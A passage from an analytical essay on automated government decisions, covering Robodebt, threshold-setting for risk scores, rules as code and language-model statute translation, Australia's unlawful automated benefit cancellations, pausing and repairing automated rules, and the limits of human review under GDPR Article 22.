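That instruction affected most people in the scheme. Only about 40% of those in the 2015 pilots made contact. Many people no longer received benefits and had moved house or stopped checking their online accounts. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. Some people replied and confirmed that the annual total was correct, but nobody had warned them that the program would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through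 the online process, had debts based on averaging.

The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters because it wanted people to respond online. This omission and the choice of default made each other worse, though neither would have looked like a decision about who was entitled to a benefit.

Designers can write down exceptions they know about. The royal commission recommended that the agency document any group it means to exclude from a compliance process and put the mechanism for excluding them in the technical specification. This is sensible but doesn't help with exceptions nobody thought of. A programmer has to anticipate emergencies that an officer at the roadside could respond to when they happen.

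Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that legislators wrote many laws assuming officials would be lenient and miss most offences. They conclude that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgment, and even some inefficiency, at another. For example, if cameras detect every speeding car, people might decide which drivers get a ticket.

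Officials have never shown leniency evenly. The Dutch grants official who gave a girl less money because she could sew was also using judgment. If a legislature wants some tolerance for speeding drivers, it could write that into the law so that it applies to everyone. Human judgment is easier to defend in circumstances that nobody can list in advance.

### Setting the threshold

Tolerances are a simple kind of threshold. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and some police forces issue automatic tickets only for speeds more than 14 km/h over the limit. Who gets fined depends on these numbers as much as on the statute.

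For a scoring model, the right threshold follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that a person has broken the rule. If the agency flags the person, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a wrong flag. If it leaves the person alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed case. Flagging is better when

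(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrong flag is nine times worse than a missed case, the threshold for flagging someone is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.6 probability of having broken the rule, and a wrong flag counts as 9 units of harm and a missed case as 1. An agency using 0.5 as a neutral-looking default would flag them all, producing 400 wrong flags and 3,600 units of harm. Flagging none of them would produce 600 missed cases and 600 units of harm.

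The formula assumes that the score is a real probability, so that nine in ten people who score 0.9 have broken the rule. It also leaves out the agency's cost of checking. If every check costs c, whatever it finds, the threshold rises to (C_FP + c) / (C_FP + C_FN). The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. A clerk quietly looking at a file does much less harm than a stopped payment, so the same model needs a lower threshold for flagging files to review than for stopping payments.

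Someone has to judge how bad it is to accuse an honest person compared with paying a dishonest one, because no dataset contains that ratio. This is a policy decision, even if a data analyst makes it by accepting the software's default. The formula can also show what ratio an existing threshold implies. An agency that flags everyone above 0.2 is acting as though a missed case were four times as bad as a wrong flag, and a policy maker can ask whether anyone intended that.

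Poland based its cut-offs on the share of unemployed people the ministry wanted in each profile. The scores weren't probabilities, and nobody had estimated people's chances of finding work. An internal ministry report from 2013 set a target of 20% in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, for "practical, economic and strategic" reasons. The team tried different versions of the formula on pilot data until the results matched the target. In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, again without telling parliament or the public. It estimated that this would affect more than a tenth of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands. More of them probably gained access to help than lost it, but under the statute decisions were supposed to be based on need, and the new target didn't reflect any change in people's needs.

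### Testing against the law

Agencies don't always test a program by comparing its output with the law. Poland's pilot ran in 24 employment offices for about three months. It helped the team improve the wording of the questions and reach the target proportions, but it couldn't show whether people had received appropriate help, because nobody had defined appropriate help.

Australia made the right comparison before Robodebt began. The Attorney-General's Department reports that in 2014 the Department of Human Services compared debts based on averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand. Just over 95% of the amounts differed. That figure includes differences of any size, so it doesn't show how large the typical error was. It should still have been enough to stop anyone from using the average on its own, but work on the proposal sped up.

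The later technical testing was also poor. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot, and postponed user testing of the screens until 2017. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It could also count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Better testing would have caught these faults, but the program would still have averaged people's income.

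The speed-limit experiment suggests an inexpensive additional test. An agency could ask two teams to program the same provision separately, run both programs on the same cases and look at every disagreement. Some would come from ordinary bugs. The others would show where the rule has more than one reasonable reading, and the agency could send those back to the policy maker. The method would miss any misreading both teams shared, so they would need to work from the statute rather than a shared specification.

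### Publishing the law as code

Supporters of an approach called rules as code want governments to publish executable versions of laws alongside the text, so that agencies, companies and citizens don't each have to write their own. Researchers turned the British Nationality Act into a program as early as the 1980s, using Prolog, a language in which programmers write logical rules and the computer works out what follows.

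*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the current practice to New Zealand's Better Rules programme, which began in 2018. That year, Denmark started requiring new legislation to be ready for digital administration. France's public finance administration has coded parts of the country's tax law in Catala, and the Australian state of New South Wales published its first machine-readable regulation in 2020.

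The strongest argument for the approach is that programming exposes ambiguity while legislators can still fix it. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that formalising a body of law "forces you to understand it in a far deeper way". A drafter who tried to code a speeding law would soon have to ask whether ten minutes above the limit is one offence, and one who tried to code Poland's regulation would have had to ask whether a person could have two reasons for registering. A parliament or minister can answer such questions if they come up during drafting, but a programmer will probably answer them if they come up after the law has passed.

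*Catala* makes a related case for having lawyers and programmers work together from the start. They share one document, in which each piece of legal text appears next to the code that applies it. A lawyer can then check the interpretation directly, and when parliament amends an article, the programmers know which code to change. Interviews inside a French administration convinced Catala's designers that the usual division of labour between lawyers and programmers was artificial.

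Turning a law into code can take more interpretation than people expect. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites DAPRECO, a coded version of the EU's data protection law, which contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules. Constitutive rules, nearly two thirds of the total, determine how things are classified, such as whether a piece of information is personal data.

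Vagueness can also be deliberate. "Appropriate" help let Polish employment offices respond to people individually, and a parliament that had replaced it with a points system would have lost that. Politicians may also leave a term vague because they can't agree on anything more precise. Coding would show them the disagreement without resolving it. (Writing simpler laws to suit computers is another possible response, with costs of its own.)

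Poland is also an awkward case for supporters, because the team there did write the program before the law. Starting early gave the ministry more freedom, because nobody outside could see what it was deciding. Timing seems to matter less than whether the people entitled to make the rule, and those it affects, can read the code and object to it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made a similar recommendation, that agencies make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. If Robodebt's code had been published, any competent reader could have seen that it divided annual income by the number of fortnights.

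### Language models as translators

Few people can both read statutes well and write formal logic, which has kept rules as code small. Language models might remove that bottleneck. The Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) reports tests by researchers at Georgetown University with two American programmes, SNAP (help with buying food) and Medicaid (health coverage), in seven states. They ran four experiments:

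1. They asked chatbots and a model, GPT-4o, general questions about eligibility.
2. They repeated this with GPT-4o while giving it the policy documents.
3. They had the model fill in a template with the eligibility rules, with and without the documents.
4. They had it write software to determine eligibility.

The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that chatbots gave mixed answers and often sounded confident when they were wrong. The models could extract usable rules when they had the documents and a well-made template. They converted rules to code better when the prompts were detailed and the policy logic was simple. The researchers concluded that people must review the output. Someone who understood the policy also had to design the template, so a person had already done part of the interpretation before the model started.

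Later tests with models stronger than GPT-4o went further. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) had models translate tax cases and some of the statutory rules into logic programs, which a computer then solved. Without worked examples, smaller models managed no more than a handful of cases. OpenAI's o3 did better writing programs without examples than it did with them or when answering directly. The paper suggests that models could eventually help encode whole legal systems, which would let policy makers see how a proposed amendment would affect tax revenue.

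*Policy→Tests*, the system in *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), converts various kinds of policy documents into machine-readable rules. Its rules were close to human-written ones, but ambiguous or context-dependent passages could make them incomplete or wrong. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) reviews an earlier test in which evaluators rated 60% of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation as good as or better than manual ones. Another project translated traffic rules into Prolog, but it started from a curated set of 20 rules and needed substantial manual work.

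Comparing a model's work with a human-made version is useful for judging the model's competence, but less useful for judging its faithfulness to the law. A model that perfectly reproduced the Polish team's questionnaire would also have reproduced the answer about working without a contract.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls it unsafe to turn English law into code without verification. It proposes that language models translate, formal systems verify and humans adjudicate. Formal verification can prove that a program is consistent and meets its specification, which is valuable, especially if a model writes thousands of rules that nobody has time to read line by line. But it doesn't show that the specification itself is right. If the specification for Robodebt had called for averaging, a correct averaging program would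 have passed.

So the people at the end of this process need to check the interpretation, which is harder than checking the code. Models could make the two-team test take very little work. An agency could have several models program the same provision and give its lawyers only the cases where the results differ. Agreement among the models would be weaker evidence of a correct interpretation than it looks, because models trained on similar text may misread the provision in the same way. The lawyers would also need the authority to send an ambiguous clause back to the policy maker, and the agency would have to wait for an answer before using the program.

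## Changing, stopping and undoing an automated rule

When a policy maker amends a rule, an official who reads about the amendment can follow it the next morning. A program that applied the old rule correctly keeps applying it until somebody rewrites the program, and several groups of people have to do their part first.

### From a new rule to new behaviour

A change usually has to pass through six steps:

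1. Notice: the people responsible for the program learn that the rule has changed.
2. Specification: someone works out what the program must now do differently.
3. Reprogramming: developers change the code and any forms, screens and letters that depend on it.
4. Testing: someone compares the new program's results with the new rule.
5. Release: the new version takes over live cases.
6. Confirmation: someone checks real decisions to see whether they have changed.

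If any step fails, the system keeps applying the old rule. If each of the six steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work 0.95⁶ = 73.5% of the time, so about one amendment in four would go wrong. Real steps aren't independent, which can make things worse. For example, if someone wrongly thinks an amendment changes nothing, they won't write a specification, so the change won't be made or tested, as happened in Australia in 2022.

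### One word in an Australian statute

Since 2018 Australia has penalised unemployed people through the Targeted Compliance Framework. People on benefits have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Those who miss enough tasks enter a "penalty zone", where a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs them a week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, and the person has to reapply and wait four weeks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the penalties.

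*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, describes a change to the law on 8 April 2022. Until then, the department's secretary had to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who had persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament replaced "must" with "may", so officials also had to decide whether the penalty was right for that person. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

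The program stayed the same. A Services Australia officer investigated the excuse and, if it wasn't good enough, recorded the failure. The computer then immediately cancelled the payment. The process had no step for officers to consider the second question, and they did not consider it. The law treats a decision by an authorised computer program as the secretary's own, so the secretary formally made these decisions.

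By 4 July 2024 the system had cancelled the payments of 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second report on the case, counts 985 cancellations because some people lost their payment more than once. Some press reports give the number of people as 9,642 because they misread a footnote mark after "964" in the Ombudsman's overview as a digit. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of people using the employment service.

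### How the notice got lost

DEWR believed the amendment would bring the law into line with the department's existing practice, and the explanatory memorandum reflected that intention. But the memorandum also described flexibility not to cancel when a penalty wasn't appropriate, and the wording parliament passed was broad.

The department's policy staff and lawyers had enough information between them to spot the problem, but the policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendments were therefore "never designed to support automation of decisions".

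Services Australia nearly spotted the problem. On 23 April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, the agency asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". It met with DEWR four days later. In a follow-up email, DEWR repeated that the bill wasn't meant to change any processes and said it understood that Services Australia had identified no impacts. The agency raised no further concerns, and it couldn't show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view. The government introduced the bill, which contained many other measures, a month later.

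### Why the checks missed it

Before each release, DEWR tested the software against its business rules, the working instructions that staff had derived from the law. The program followed those rules correctly, but they were out of date, and the Ombudsman found no assurance that anyone compared the program with the statute. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that the legislation didn't support, but they were unlikely to flag an automatic cancellation because the agency assumed that such cancellations were lawful.

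The same department did find other faults in the same system. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) lists several, including one that began in 2018 and kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone too long. IT staff noticed it in 2020, but the department misjudged it while obligations were on hold because of the pandemic, and did not release a fix until August 2023. The fix created a new fault that affected another 73 people.

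A single test case written from the statute would probably have exposed the 2022 mistake. The case could have been a person with no reasonable excuse who missed an appointment in the morning and attended in the afternoon. The new law changed the correct result from a penalty to a pause for an officer to decide, and the program had no way to produce that pause.

The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions recommends continuous monitoring, and testing from the legislation upwards whenever an agency modifies a system. Agencies also need to test when the law changes. The software didn't change in this case, so tests run only after software changes would have missed the error.

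### From discovery to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue noticed that the cancellations might be unlawful. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice on this. It received draft advice in March 2024, stopped the cancellations on 4 July and received the final version in September.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. But he thought that after the March draft, DEWR knew enough to act without delay. By carrying on, DEWR made job seekers bear the risk that it was wrong.

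Wrongly continuing was a much worse mistake than wrongly pausing, even though any pause suspends a penalty that parliament authorised. A needless pause would have let some people keep, for a few weeks, a payment they should have lost, whereas continuing unlawfully took income from people already below the poverty line. The threshold formula for scoring models also works for this decision. If wrongly continuing is nine times as bad as wrongly pausing, the department should pause once the chance that the decisions are unlawful exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, without waiting for a final legal opinion.

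### The arithmetic of delay

The harm from a faulty system grows in a simple way:

wrong decisions = wrong decisions per day × days until correction

The Australian system cancelled the payments of 964 people in about 27 months, an average of about 36 a month. At that rate, it would have cancelled the payments of about 360 people in the ten months between discovery and pause, more than 100 of them after the draft advice arrived.

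These numbers are small only because the program handled few cases. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong produces 100 wrong decisions a day. It would pass the Australian total on its tenth day. Six weeks spent deciding whether to ask a lawyer would add 4,200 wrong decisions, and a ten-month delay would add about 30,000.

The delay has two main parts: the time until somebody notices the problem, which was about 17 months in Australia, and the time until somebody acts, which was about 10 months. Better tests shorten the time to notice. An agency can shorten the time to act by agreeing in advance what will trigger a pause. For example, it could agree to pause a class of decisions within a week of receiving written legal doubts about them, unless a named official signs a written reason for continuing.

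The formula counts every wrong decision equally, whether it results in a parking fine or a month without income. It also leaves out how long each person waits for repayment.

### What a working stop needs

A stop has to cover everything that might be wrong. The July 2024 pause applied to cancellations for persistent failures. The Ombudsman counted another 45 people whose payments the automated system wrongly cancelled after that date under a provision the pause didn't cover. This provision applies to people whose payment is on hold and who don't "reconnect" with employment services within four weeks.

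DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces the fault in these cases to a change in December 2020. The system used the wrong dates to calculate the four weeks, so people lost two days. Staff discovered this in September 2024 while changing the software for other reasons.

The pause also left out payment reductions, even though the 2022 amendment had made those discretionary in the same subsection. DEWR kept imposing them for another eight months. It ended up stopping five kinds of decision, one after another:

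| Paused | Kind of decision | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancellation for persistent failures | Still paused |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| 5 March 2025 | Cancellation for "unemployment failures" | Still paused |
| 6 March 2025 | Reduction for persistent failures | Still paused |
| 5 July 2025 | Penalties for refusing suitable work | Suspensions resumed 26 October 2026, cancellations still paused |

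A narrow pause disrupts less, but whoever orders it has to know which decisions share the fault. DEWR didn't know which ones did. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte finished a review of the system and could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. An agency in that position would do better to stop every decision that might share the fault and restart each kind once someone has checked it.

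An agency that stops an automated rule also has to inform the staff who apply the stop and the people it protects. DEWR applied its pause manually. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found a letter from February 2025, seven months into the pause, that still warned a job seeker that their next failure could lead to cancellation. In October 2025, the department was still strengthening its checks that the pauses remained in effect, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*.

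The secretary didn't need new legislation to pause decisions. She relied on her general responsibility for administering the law, and told the Senate that she could pause decisions whenever she had reasonable concerns about their legality. The department delayed because it was reluctant to act on incomplete advice.

### Doing the work without the system

An agency can't easily stop an automated system without a fallback, meaning the staff, knowledge and procedures to do the work without the system. How much of a fallback it needs depends on what happens when the system does nothing. If a penalty system stops, people keep their money, which an agency can tolerate for some time. If the Dutch child benefit program stopped, families would go unpaid. The SVB would then need enough trained staff to decide claims by hand, or an emergency rule such as paying everyone the same amount as last time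 and correcting it later. The emergency rule would be cheap and quick, but it wouldn't help the parents of a newborn.

Australia could stop its penalties, but it had no quick way to resume them lawfully. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), Duggan, the department's current secretary, expects the remaining penalties to return in the first quarter of 2027, once people are making the key decisions. By then, the cancellation that parliament made discretionary in 2022 will have been out of use for about two and a half years. It came up only about 36 times a month, so a staff shortage is unlikely to fully explain the delay. Connected decisions and unstable software, which can also hold up new policies, probably account for much of it. The Point (2026) reports that the government set aside 44 million Australian dollars for the repairs,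 largely to pay for human decision-makers.

### Repairing past decisions

Stopping a program does not undo the harm it has already caused. DEWR began contacting the 964 people on 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause and more than three years after the first cancellations.

Department staff checked the old records case by case to decide whether each person would still have lost the payment if an officer had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation for 651 people and repaid 604 of them a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445. People not recommended for compensation could send more information, and 54 did.

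DEWR argued that the compensation scheme required it to establish the actual loss in each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because people had to find evidence about their lives years earlier to correct the department's mistake. The first letter they received didn't include the date of the cancellation.

The Ombudsman has the better argument. Nobody can reliably reconstruct a judgment that no officer made, especially from records created to answer a different question. Paying the other 360 people the same average amount would have cost about A$520,000. For the earlier software faults, DEWR did repay about 1,280 of 1,326 people.

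Blanket repayment is a harder choice for the reconnection cancellations. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, puts these at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause. DEWR pointed out that most people who didn't reconnect reported having a job three months later, so many may have lost nothing, but people who were ill or never saw the message may have lost money. In October 2026, DEWR started inviting people to claim compensation, in batches, beginning with those most likely to qualify. Anyone else affected can also apply. Welfare groups objected to restarting the cancellations that month, saying the department still hadn't answered their questions.

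Repair is much easier if an agency prepares for it. The system can store the facts it used for each decision, the version of the rule and the date. Staff can then list everyone a faulty version affected and rerun their cases. If the fault is a missing human judgment, as it was here, rerunning the program won't supply that judgment, but the agency will at least know whom to contact.

### When nobody has a stop button

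Some designers have tried to build systems that no one can stop. A blockchain is a shared record that thousands of computers keep in agreement, and some blockchains also run programs. No administrator can edit or halt such a program unless its developers included that power. This design is attractive because it prevents officials from making exceptions for friends.

The DAO, launched in 2016, was an investment fund that worked this way on Ethereum. Investors put in about 150 million dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and planned to vote on which projects to support. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in English.

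On 17 June 2016 an attacker began to drain the fund. Members could withdraw their share, but the program sent the money before it reduced the member's recorded balance. Someone with a balance of 100 could therefore request 100 and, while the payment was still going through, request it again. The program would pay a second time because the recorded balance was still 100. The attacker automated this and took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. Some people argued that the withdrawals weren't theft, since the code allowed every one of them.

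The attacker couldn't spend the money yet, because withdrawals went into a new fund with the same code, which held them for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers first proposed freezing the money, but dropped the plan when researchers found it would expose the whole network to attack. On 20 July most of the network adopted a fork, a new version of the shared record, which moved the ether to a program that let investors take it back. A minority refused and carried on with the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

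People stopped and undid a supposedly unstoppable program, but only because the waiting period gave them time and they could persuade most of a large community to act. The repair was simple compared with Australia's, because the blockchain recorded where all the money was and nobody had gone without food while waiting for it. Opponents of the fork worried that a majority that could reverse a theft could also reverse a payment it disliked.

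Many later projects wrote their controls into the code. A time delay makes every rule change public for some days before it takes effect, so that users can examine it or withdraw their money. A pause power lets named people stop certain functions at once. The two work best together, because a delay slows repairs as much as attacks. In September 2021, an update to Compound, a lending program on Ethereum, started giving some users far too many reward tokens, putting tens of millions of dollars at risk. Nobody could pause the payouts, and any correction required a voting process that took about a week.

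Anyone who can stop a system can abuse that power. The holder of a blockchain pause key could freeze people's money and demand a favour, and anyone who stole the key could do the same. A minister could halt tax inspections to please donors. Designers can limit the danger by letting the holder stop a function but not change the rules or move money. They can also make a pause expire after, say, 30 days unless a larger body renews it, and require a public announcement on the first day.

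Australia's pause had no expiry date, and the first public mention of it came almost five months after it began, in a note to DEWR's quarterly statistics. Few would object to this use of the power, because the pause protected people from unlawful decisions, but a secretary who simply disliked the penalty could also have suspended it without announcing it.

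## Human review of individual decisions

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to correct mistakes in individual cases, since pausing a whole class of decisions is a clumsy way to deal with one family's wrong assessment. The reviewer checks single outputs and may change them. This is meant to combine a computer's consistency with a person's judgment, but studies of reviewers have found mostly disappointing results. In some offices, reviewers hardly ever changed the computer's output, while in others they changed it often and made the decisions worse.

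### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. National laws can therefore allow many routine administrative decisions to be made without staff, as most Dutch child benefit decisions are.

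Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to avoid the article, an agency could just have someone click "approve". European regulators tried to close that gap in 2017 with guidance that says human involvement must be meaningful, not token. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same might be true of a risk score that a benefits agency's caseworkers nearly always follow.

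The United Kingdom loosened its rules on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. The new articles permit significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Under Article 22C, the organisation has to tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person who intervenes is on the loop rather than in the loop.

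Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems, which include many that decide on public benefits, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence contradicts it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

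### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaking Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts if it detected signs of fraud or if their customer ratings were too low, and permanently blocked them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while blocked. Uber was applying its own company rules, but a benefits agency could use the same mechanism.

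The regulator didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough, because it found none. The reason for applying Article 22 was the "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint. Uber has appealed. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, since low ratings led it to deactivate only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. (That figure leaves out anyone it blocked over suspected fraud.)

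In an earlier case about the quality of review, Uber argued before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that a human was in the loop. The court rejected this in April 2023 and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The Dutch regulator has since tried to describe what would count as meaningful. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) summarises its draft guidance from March 2025, which says that reviewers need real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it. The regulator is more relaxed about algorithms that only choose whom to check. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), a piece of advice from the same regulator, accepts automated risk selection without a specific law if the agency has dealt with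 the risk of discrimination beforehand and a person then reviews the selected cases meaningfully. (The law may change again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22 that would give organisations more room to decide by automated means alone.)

These tests cover what reviewers are allowed to do and whether they do it. An agency can pass them without showing that its reviewers improve decisions.

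### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise an official's discretion to disagree, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

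Green objects that people can't do this job. American judges could already overrule risk scores, and often did so to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output could make people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. Green's general explanation for these failures is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

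Another weakness of a right to ask for review afterwards is that people have to know about it and have the energy to use it. PPC Land cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had this right.

Green also objects that requiring a reviewer makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence.

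A reviewer also gives managers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better reviewers wouldn't answer this objection, because if a system is unjust even when it is accurate, competent review only makes it easier to defend.

Green would require an agency to publish a report justifying an algorithm before using it. The report would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the proposed algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that people can oversee it in practice. The agency would test this oversight in experiments, preferably first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green models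 the proposal partly on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Some of Green's criticisms apply to his own proposal, because councillors reading a technical report from the agency that wants the tool may not understand what they are checking either. Their approval would give a bad system more legitimacy than a clerk's signature does. Green wants agencies to assume that human oversight is ineffective until evidence shows otherwise, but he gives no comparable evidence that councils reject bad algorithms. Agencies can also leave out important information, as officials did when they removed any mention of averaging from the Robodebt proposal before it went to Cabinet.

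The comparison still favours Green on whether people can do the job. A council considers one system before it has harmed anyone and can take weeks over it, whereas a clerk may have a few minutes for each of several thousand files. The council can also reject the whole system, which a clerk can't do. Outsiders can challenge a published report that includes test results. I expect the worry about false legitimacy to remain wherever the agency controls what goes into the report.

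### Reviewers who mostly agreed

Clerks in Polish employment offices overrode the software's recommended profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. Researchers found several reasons: clerks had little time to think about each case, they feared trouble with supervisors if an override turned out badly, and some believed the computer was more objective than they were.

The number of overrides may understate the clerks' influence. Clerks entered most of the answers used to produce each profile, so an experienced clerk who disliked the likely result could enter a different answer instead of overriding it, and this would not be counted as an override.

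Michigan offers a rare comparison of fraud findings made with and without staff involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find fraudulent claims. The program looked for discrepancies in people's records, sent them questionnaires, and could issue a fraud finding if they didn't reply in time. When the agency later reviewed its findings, 85% of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

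Cases were not assigned to staff at random, so the figures don't show that staff halved the error rate. The figures also cover only the people the agency accused, not those whom staff cleared. Suppose that in both groups, 85 of every 100 people the computer flagged had committed no fraud. If staff kept the 15 real cases and cleared 73 of the other 85, they would have caught 86% of the computer's mistakes, which is a very good rate, but the 12 they missed would still make up 44% of the 27 people accused.

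In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to score applications for risk, and staff checked high-scoring ones by hand. The model used nationality as a predictor (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*). Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewers received no information about why an application had scored highly.

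Reviewers in that position know only that a file has a high score. If they find nothing wrong, they can't tell whether the score was mistaken or whether they looked in the wrong place. They also can't tell when a score was given for a bad reason. Green's evidence suggests that explanations seldom help people judge whether a particular prediction is right. But if the screen had listed nationality among the reasons, the reviewers would have learned something important about the system, even if it didn't help them assess the file.

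### Reviewers who disagreed

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by giving Dutch participants advice that conflicted with other evidence, and varying whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. In two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare scandal, they found neither automation bias nor this stereotype effect. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

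The null result on automation bias doesn't rule out over-reliance, because people who don't favour an algorithm over an expert may still defer too much to both. A survey experiment also can't show how someone behaves after a year with the same tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people change as they keep using the algorithm. Users might come to trust it too much, tire of its alerts and ignore them, or learn when to rely on it.

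Judges show even less sign of deference. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed studies of judges who see a risk score before deciding on bail, sentencing or parole, and found no evidence of over-reliance. The first field trial had a sample of 1,891 and randomly varied whether the court received the score. When the court had a recommendation, it followed it 70% of the time but made about as many errors about reoffending as it did without one. In Virginia, the influence of the recommendations declined over time.

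Judges overrode 30% of the tool's recommendations, which suggests they were not approving them automatically, but the trial found no measurable improvement. This may be partly because of the quality of the recommendations. One analysis found that, taken alone, they were less accurate than human decisions and unnecessarily harsh about cash bail. Overrides can also introduce judges' own biases. In Virginia, departures from the advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

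A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which didn't predict much.

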